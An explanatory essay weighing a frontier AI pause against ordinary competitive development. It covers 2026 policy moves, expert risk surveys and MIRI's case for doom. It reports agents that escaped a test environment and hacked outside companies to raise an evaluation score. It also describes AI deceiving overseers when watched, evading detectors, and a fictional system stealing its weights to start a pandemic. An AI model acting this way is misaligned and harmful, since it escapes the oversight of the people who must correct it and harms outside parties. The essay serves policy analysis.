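# Would pausing frontier AI improve the odds of a good outcome over muddling through?

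## What exactly is being compared?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leaders, and Chinese developers are some way behind. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Critics, and now many of the developers, doubt that progress in alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) is keeping up with AI capabilities. Their most serious fear is AI takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems, with or without human extinction.

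Calls to stop or slow frontier AI development date back to at least 2023. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined them in part, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. A frontier pause is a halt or sharp slowdown in developing AI systems more capable than the best existing ones, while people go on using the systems they already have. The alternative, muddling through, is ordinary development, in which competing developers advance under voluntary policies and piecemeal law and fix problems as they appear.

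### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom brought the old idiom into the study of policy with his 1959 paper "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". The standard advice to officials at the time was to rank all their values, list every possible policy, work out the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom replied that nobody knows enough to do this on a complicated question, and that people who must agree on a policy seldom agree on the values behind it. He argued that officials actually compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, settle on one that enough parties can accept, see what goes wrong and adjust at the next round.

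He meant this as a defence. Officials taking a small step have less to predict, and they can usually reverse it before the damage spreads. Rival agencies and interest groups also watch for harms that the others overlook. This works only if somebody notices the errors early and can still correct them, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether that will be true of its errors.

Ordinary AI development in late 2026 fits Lindblom's description fairly well, with companies in the place of agencies. Competition is intense. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down for safety has competitive disadvantages, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The law is patchy, as American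 states have led on regulation and politicians in Washington are still arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws.

Voluntary policies fill some of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi judged that evaluators are not getting all of it, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors.

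Companies also fix problems after they occur. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A company that pauses for a few weeks to fix a fault and then resumes is still muddling through.

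### A frontier pause

The word "pause" covers very different proposals. Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that a group of researchers and forecasters who debated the idea in 2023 could not agree on what they meant by it. David Manheim, one of the participants, thought afterward that many opponents had argued against something supporters weren't asking for. To know which pause someone means, one has to ask who would stop, what they would stop doing, and what would end the pause.

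In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. A leading company can do this without anyone's agreement if it is willing to let its lead shrink, where its lead is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability. A government can impose a pause on all the companies in its territory. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the United States could do this today with little set-up time. The group adds in *How to pace the US frontier* that this would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. In a mutual pause, all leading developers or countries stop together.

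What stops can be quite narrow. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in 2023, concerned only training, the long computation that produces a new model. The AI Futures Project lists four other possibilities, roughly in order of difficulty:

- Companies stop improving frontier models altogether, including those they keep in-house. A government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute (the processing capacity of their chips) on running finished models for outside customers. They might still stockpile training data beforehand.
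- Companies spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the forecasters assume that the safety work would yield capability gains worth about another 5%.
- Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This rule would cost little if AI contributes little to research. It would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything.
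- Companies may do as they like provided that outside assessors put the existential risk from their operations below a ceiling, for instance 1% a month. The figure is an illustration, and the forecasters themselves call it enormously high beside the limits that regulators set for aircraft.

Delaying the public release of a finished model is part of muddling through by the definition above. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats release delays separately because they do not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

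When a pause ends matters as much as when it starts. The 2023 letter called for six months, but Alexander observed that nobody in the debate was willing to defend that version, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. Others would tie the pause to capability, starting shortly before AI becomes dangerous and stopping before a rival catches up. Manheim preferred to wait until there is a regulator that can examine new models. A pause can also end when there is evidence of safety. *Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper from the period of GPT-4, proposes that developers stop when evaluations find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a survey of 51 specialists that the paper cites, 93% agreed with the idea, but it was easy to agree in principle when no model was close to having such capabilities.

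A slowdown, unlike a halt, also needs a baseline. Dean Ball, who signed the July 2026 letter described below, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, one that would still leave AI advancing much faster than it does now. This is consistent if AI research is about to speed up. Suppose automated research would otherwise fit four years of progress at the present rate into one. A rule that spread that progress over two years would halve the pace, but progress would still be twice as fast as now. The baseline here is what would otherwise have happened, so a rule of that strength counts as a frontier pause, but a 14-day wait does not.

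### What counts as a good outcome

A good outcome is one in which humanity survives, keeps control of its future and is not permanently subjugated, whether by AI systems or by people using them. In some ways this is a low bar. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A world that recovered from this would still meet the definition, as would one with severe unemployment.

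In another way the bar is high, because a good outcome requires more than preventing AI takeover. An aligned system does what its developers intend, and they, or whoever seizes the system from them, may intend to rule. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that centralised power is the biggest threat from AI, because AI systems could be more loyal subordinates than people and because they let anyone with money or office convert it into intelligence more efficiently than before. He therefore opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer corporations. But someone worried mainly about AI takeover might want a few closely watched projects, since a handful of developers would be easier to inspect and stop.

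Preventing a concentration of power can also make a pause harder to achieve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent such a concentration. That seems right, but each additional competitor is also another party that would have to stop for a mutual pause to work. The design of a pause can also reduce one danger while increasing the other. The AI Futures Project regards a ceiling on risk as the best rule in principle, but concedes that a malicious government could use it against a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a fixed share of compute that applies to everyone. On this definition, a pause that prevents takeover by giving a government an unchallengeable monopoly has failed, just as a pause that collapses has.

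### The comparison as a formula

Suppose that governments or companies are deciding whether to attempt a pause of some specified kind. Let *m* be the chance of a good outcome if they do not, and development muddles through. Let *h* be the chance of a good outcome if they attempt the pause and it holds, that is, lasts until the condition for ending it arrives. Let *f* be the chance of a good outcome if they attempt it and it fails, because participants cheat, walk out or find themselves overtaken by someone who never joined. Finally, let *q* be the chance that it holds. The attempt leads to a good outcome with probability *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*, and it is the better choice when

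*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f* > *m*.

As long as *h* is greater than *f*, one can rearrange this as

*q* > (*m* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. A pause is worth attempting only if it is more likely than this to hold. If a failed pause would leave the world no worse off than muddling through (*f* at least as large as *m*), the break-even chance is zero or less, and even a pause that is unlikely to hold is worth attempting. If *m* is greater than *h*, the break-even chance exceeds 1, and no pause is worth attempting, however likely it is to hold. In the hard cases, *m* lies between *f* and *h*.

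We can't assign values to these letters until we specify which pause we mean. A single company can be nearly sure of keeping its own promise to stop, so *q* is high, but *h* may be barely higher than *m* because rivals would still be advancing. For a pause by all the leading countries, *h* is plausibly much higher and *q* much lower. An advocate who combines *q* from the first case with *h* from the second can make pausing look much better than it is, and an opponent can do the reverse.

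The letters are chances of clearing the bar, so the formula doesn't account for how soon or how comfortably it is cleared. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a pause would lead to deaths that faster development would have prevented, and those deaths have to be weighed separately.

Most of what follows concerns one variable at a time. Forecasters' odds, and the arguments over whether muddling through is nearly hopeless or likely to work, bear on *m*. What researchers could do with extra time, and when that time would be most useful, bears on *h*. Whether a pause could hold while rivals have reasons to continue bears on *q*. The ways a pause could backfire bear mainly on *f*, though some also lower *h*. How much weight to give the claim of near-certain failure depends on how to average over very different values of *m*.

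### Who asks for what in 2026

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as the ability to brake if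 needed, not a call for a stop or a pause. In the terms above, they want someone to raise *q* before anyone decides whether to use it.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, telling the companies in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace frontier AI development are "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe.

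Amodei's essay came about six weeks after the July letter. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had set them. His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but he thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length would meet the definition of a frontier pause, even though he calls it pacing. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and made the same offer on evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company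 xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

On 30 November both companies made more specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that, according to UA.News, would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and would let a regulator extend the wait. Amodei would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond set capability levels without matching safeguards. Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with proof of safeguards required before each new level. They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

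Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his reasons bear on different parts of the comparison. The risk that authoritarian states might build AI first bears on *q* and *f*. His claim that AI can be built safely supports a high *m*, and the benefits a pause would delay are a separate consideration. Mowshowitz asked whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's essay doesn't answer this, so it leaves unclear whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

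Others want a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, drew over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill of June 2026 would instead suspend the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI's dangers. Companies could still train models in existing data centres.

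President Donald Trump opposes all of this. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position to rivalry with China and a preference for minimal regulation, and describes Congress as divided and inactive. His administration has nonetheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

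The Democrats' sweeping victory in the November midterms may change the position in Congress. Investors sold AI shares heavily because they expected tighter rules, but one executive NDTV interviewed for *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* thought data centres already under construction would keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

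## What odds do researchers and forecasters give?

People estimating *m*, the chance that muddling through ends well, will probably look first at surveys of how likely AI researchers and forecasters think a catastrophe is. Individual answers range from zero to at least 95%, and all are personal judgments about something that has never happened. The questions in the main surveys also aren't specifically about muddling through, so converting their figures into *m* takes some work.

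### The main surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the top AI venues. Its newest paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In one question, the team asked for the chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity.

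The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research, ran a second survey, polling attendees in February 2026. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records on short-range questions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives their answers as reported in Globaia's *How It Could Go*.

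| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |

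The means are much higher, 18.3% for the researchers and 34.1% for the safety leaders, because a minority in each group gives very high figures. About a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25% or more. Among the safety leaders, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or above. Forecasts in the tournament varied even more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The Institute later had sceptical and concerned forecasters work together to examine why they disagree.

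Even the superforecasters' figure is not negligible by engineering standards. Globaia spreads each forecast evenly over 75 years, which turns 0.38% into roughly 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% into 1 in 2,500. It gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the risk of failure that society tolerates for a single existing dam. The even spread is artificial, though. If the danger comes mainly when AI overtakes people, most of the risk falls within a few years, and the yearly chance in those years is far higher. The same conversion isn't possible for the AI researchers' 10%, because their question had no date.

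### Why these figures are not estimates of *m*

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. To arrive at that number, she must have some view, however vague, on whether governments or companies will slow AI down. Say she thinks a slowdown has a one-in-three chance, and that the risk is 10% with a slowdown and 25% without one. Her overall figure is

1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 25% = 20%.

If catastrophe is the only way to miss a good outcome, her *m* is 75%. Subtracting her published figure from 100% gives 80%, which is too high because the published figure already includes the protection she expects from a slowdown that may not happen.

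A second forecaster might also put the chance of a slowdown at one in three, but fear that it would let a careless developer get ahead. He puts the risk at 30% with a slowdown and 15% without one, so his overall figure is also 20%. The two forecasters would give the same overall figure in a survey, even though she would support a slowdown and he would oppose it.

The size of the error in *m* depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is. Let *s* be that probability and *r* the overall risk, with *r*₁ the risk given a slowdown and *r*₀ the risk without one. Then *r* = *s r*₁ + (1 − *s*)*r*₀, which rearranges to

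*r*₀ = (*r* − *s r*₁) / (1 − *s*).

With *r* at 20% and *s* at 5%, *r*₀ must lie between about 16% and 21%, whatever *r*₁ is. Most researchers in December 2024 probably thought a sharp slowdown very unlikely. If so, their overall figures may be fairly close to the risk they would assign to ordinary development. But *r*₁ could still be anything from zero to 100%. The decision depends on the difference between *m* and *h*, the chance of a good outcome if a pause holds. Even in this favourable case, the surveys allow a rough estimate of *m* and no estimate of *h*.

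Measuring that difference requires conditional estimates, which state what the forecaster should assume. These can differ a lot from unconditional ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up enough, within the next few years, to match the advances of 2018–2024 in two years. Superforecasters said 8%, rising to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

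Conditional estimates of catastrophe are rarer, though Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has published separate risk estimates for different plans. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% without more safeguards. That condition is close to muddling through, but the outcome is much milder than humanity losing control of its future, since over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses would qualify.

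*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event, where the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023. The added word may have led people to set aside the possibility of a slowdown. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, when AI was considerably more capable. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the word.

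A conditional estimate can mislead as well. A forecaster asked to imagine a slowdown will naturally also imagine what caused it. Governments might act only after AI had done something terrible, in which case the world would be unusually dangerous with or without a pause. Or they might act because they were unusually good at cooperating, which would make the world safer in other ways too. None of the large surveys has asked for the estimate the decision requires, which is the risk if governments or companies attempted a specified pause under current conditions.

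### The question about speed

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The question, as reproduced in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". About 35% preferred slower progress, about 35% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*.

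The survey repeated the question in December 2024, and opinion had barely changed. Portfolio reports that 34% favoured a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The largest reported change was in support for "much slower", which rose from 5% to 9%. In 2023, about three times as many respondents had chosen "much faster" as "much slower".

In the question, all projects change speed together, so respondents were in effect judging whether a mutual slowdown that was certain to hold, with no rivals carrying on, would be an improvement. This makes their answers the closest thing to a survey result on whether *h* exceeds *m*, and the researchers split evenly. Half of them put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, so evidently some people who take the risk seriously do not think slower progress would reduce it, or think its drawbacks would be too great.

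There are good reasons not to treat the even split as a vote on a frontier pause. "Slower" can mean only slightly slower. A respondent's optimism may also rest as much on cures and prosperity as on survival. And the pace of December 2024 is no longer the relevant baseline if, as Amodei and others claim, AI has since begun to speed up its own development. A researcher who was content with the pace then might want a slowdown now just to get back to it.

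There is little newer evidence. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's first essay. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the poll does not show that opinion has shifted since 2024.

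### Who answers, and what they think the question means

The safety leaders are the easiest group to discount, because people who think AI poses little danger seldom make a career of preventing it or get invited to a summit on existential security. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent advocates of those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that the sample leans towards concern, but thought many people had probably answered before reading much of the material. Selection is also strong in the interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former AI company staff. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*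 notes that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

The direction of any bias in the AI Impacts sample is harder to determine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 edition was biased towards alarm. With a 10% response rate, worried researchers could easily be overrepresented. Grace replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Her team checked the 2023 edition for participation bias and found that most of the groups it could compare responded at similar rates. Within each group, though, worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply.

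There is also a bias in the other direction. The newest paper says its sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which interviewed 25 leading researchers, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies, so the people missing from the survey may expect faster change than those in it. They may also know more about unreleased systems, though they have money and careers at stake.

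Question wording can change the results as much as the choice of respondents. The 2023 survey asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst category 9% on average. When the same survey asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, the mean was 16.2%, though the median was 5% for both questions. Some people may have given the worst outcome less weight because they saw it alongside four less terrible ones.

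The forecasts of when AI will arrive show a much larger gap. In the 2024 survey, machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation by 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Portfolio reports that the authors are not sure why they are 56 years apart.

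Respondents also interpreted the same wording differently. One safety leader did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future after today's humans were gone. Another's estimate came mostly from the chance of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Neither survey has a question specifically about permanent rule by a person or government using AI, which the definition of a good outcome excludes. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort devoted to this risk, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether a human dictatorship counts as disempowerment.

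It can be unclear what a forecast percentage means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers may therefore not be probabilities. Someone can expect 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario without thinking it has a 30% chance of happening.

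### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100. The nearest substitute is checking how well the same kinds of people have predicted the pace of AI, and that record gives reason to be wary of slow forecasts. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

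Forecasters who use evidence well should not keep revising their estimates in the same direction, because they should already have allowed for any trend they could see. Three revisions in one direction could be due to chance or to each survey drawing a fresh sample, but the 12-year jump between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain that way. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys and evidently surprised much of the profession. The Institute's 2022 tournament took place before the release, so its 3% and 0.38% figures don't reflect that surprise.

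LEAP should eventually give a better test, because its experts make measurable predictions. The median expert thinks generative AI will assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, and expects far less progress overall than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Researchers also disagree about what AI can already do. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers thought AI could already improve itself recursively, with each version helping to build a better one, while 35% thought this was 3 to 25 years away.

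Even if the panels have underestimated the pace of AI, they have not necessarily underestimated the danger. A single advance in AI led the superforecasters to raise their forecast of further acceleration from 8% to 18%, and faster progress would leave less time to solve alignment. But beliefs about speed account for only a little of the disagreement about risk. Among the safety leaders, those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected date and the risk, which explains about 6% of the variation in their answers. People who agree on when such systems will arrive can still disagree greatly about whether anyone will be able to control them.

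## Why do some hold that muddling through almost certainly fails?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds the most pessimistic view of muddling through. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 hoping to build superintelligence, but soon came to fear what it would do. He listed his reasons in a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.) In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who build AI themselves and reject the argument, say the book is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

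The book's thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also doesn't demand perfection, and would accept a powerful system with a slightly less than even chance of killing over a billion people. A good outcome as defined here requires more than some survivors, so if he is right about survival, *m* is even lower than the chance that anyone survives.

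The condition matters because muddling through might never produce superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance that it never does, and a 1% chance of survival if it does, then *m* could be as high as 31% even though the book's thesis is nearly true. Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope in this because they expect somebody to succeed eventually. But The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts the claim in the book's title and bets that current projects will fall short, producing systems that are superhuman only in some respects.

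### The argument in five premises

1. Training grows AI systems whose goals nobody chose or can read. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts them for months until the system does well at its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour, as Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts. They add that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the limited sense in which a chess engine that guards its queen wants to win.

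2. Goals that fit the training data can diverge from what developers intended once a system is far more capable. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans went on to invent contraception. Yudkowsky's general explanation is that training corrects beliefs better than goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training then penalises. A wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every training example gives training nothing to correct. Greater capability later opens up options that never came up in training, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off.

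3. Developers can't correct the first failure at that level. They can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but a misaligned system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from its mistakes.

4. Competition removes the time for care. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky assumes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A cautious leader can't just stick with a weak, safe system, because it would do nothing to stop the others.

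5. So survival needs several things to go right that do not go right by default. Developers would have to instil acceptable goals, make those goals hold in conditions they could not safely test, and do both before a less careful rival caught up.

### How "likely" becomes "almost certain"

Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the lethality to having a single try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. Without that limit, someone could accept that training tends to produce the wrong goals and still expect engineers to solve the problem eventually, as they have solved many others.

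An invented example shows how much retries matter. Suppose a superintelligence could go fatally wrong in 20 independent ways, and developers' preparations have a 90% chance of removing each flaw. The chance of removing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so developers with only one try would fail about 88% of the time. If they could retry, they would find and fix the remaining flaws, two on average, and soon succeed.

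However, if their preparations have a 99% chance of removing each flaw, their single try succeeds 82% of the time. So having only one try doesn't by itself make failure nearly certain. To reach that conclusion, one also has to believe that there are many potentially fatal flaws and that work on weaker systems will miss a good share of them. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes a comparison that illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. He likens superintelligence to a killer asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers who understood rockets and asteroids well enough might still have a very good chance.

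The step from "likely" to "almost certain" thus depends on having only one try and on the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for that claim. A system might behave well because it has worked out that its developers are watching. He guesses that this kind of deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, so about half of those problems would first show up after systems had begun to hide things. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict them all. Training a system against a detector of bad intentions will partly remove those intentions and partly teach the system to have ones that the detector misses.

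These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they would cause careful preparation to fail. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature. The figure is a judgment, and neither the essay nor the book contains a calculation for it.

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should expect a short pause to raise the chance of a good outcome very little. He writes that humanity would face a grave threat if it had either a time limit with unlimited safe retries or unlimited time with a single try. A frontier pause can relax the time limit, but humanity would still get only one try. He also thinks that many worlds that took the problem far more seriously than ours would die anyway. The small benefit of a short pause is one reason MIRI calls for a halt that could last decades.

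### One route to survival or all of them

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe alignment as a "survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but does not destroy humanity because people give it human values. They raise a series of challenges to this story. But humanity might survive in some other way even if alignment fails, so a proof that alignment is very unlikely to work would not show that doom is almost certain.

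The debate over the book has raised at least four ways muddling through could succeed. Developers may never manage to build superintelligence. Training may give it good enough goals. Weaker AI systems may help researchers solve alignment before they build stronger ones. Defences may also stop a misaligned system from taking over. If each route had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that all four would fail would be only 41%. For that chance to reach 95%, each route would need to have only about a 1.3% chance of working.

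The routes probably aren't independent. If nobody understands how advanced AI systems work, then training, AI-assisted research and defences could all fail for the same reason. But even if all four routes succeeded or failed together, the chance of failure in this example would be 80%. Failure is almost certain only if each route is close to hopeless on its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against each of them. They think that an AI system able to solve alignment unaided would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. They compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Yudkowsky expects rival superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, rather than keep one another in check.

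Kraus isn't convinced that the routes are closed. He finds it hard to rule out near-future systems capable enough to contribute useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. Intelligence is also not the same as power. In the book's fictional takeover, a system called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the company or the laboratories might have stopped it, and cheap AI monitors could have read its messages. Kraus adds that other AI systems would not need to be perfectly aligned to prevent widespread collusion. The Argument's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are strongest on this point, and compares human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans to outwit their parents, who usually see at once what the children never thought to hide. A lot depends on whether the first dangerous system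 is that far ahead of people or only slightly ahead.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, describes four political scenarios and rates the risks of each. Under Light-Touch, the closest to muddling through, private companies develop AI with limited government intervention. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and then controls its development everywhere. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.

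| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide authoritarian regime, become permanent. The team considers every scenario except Off Switch and Halt unacceptably risky. It also thinks Light-Touch is unstable, because it expects governments to step in once AI matters enough to their security. Today's muddling through may then turn into one of the other scenarios.

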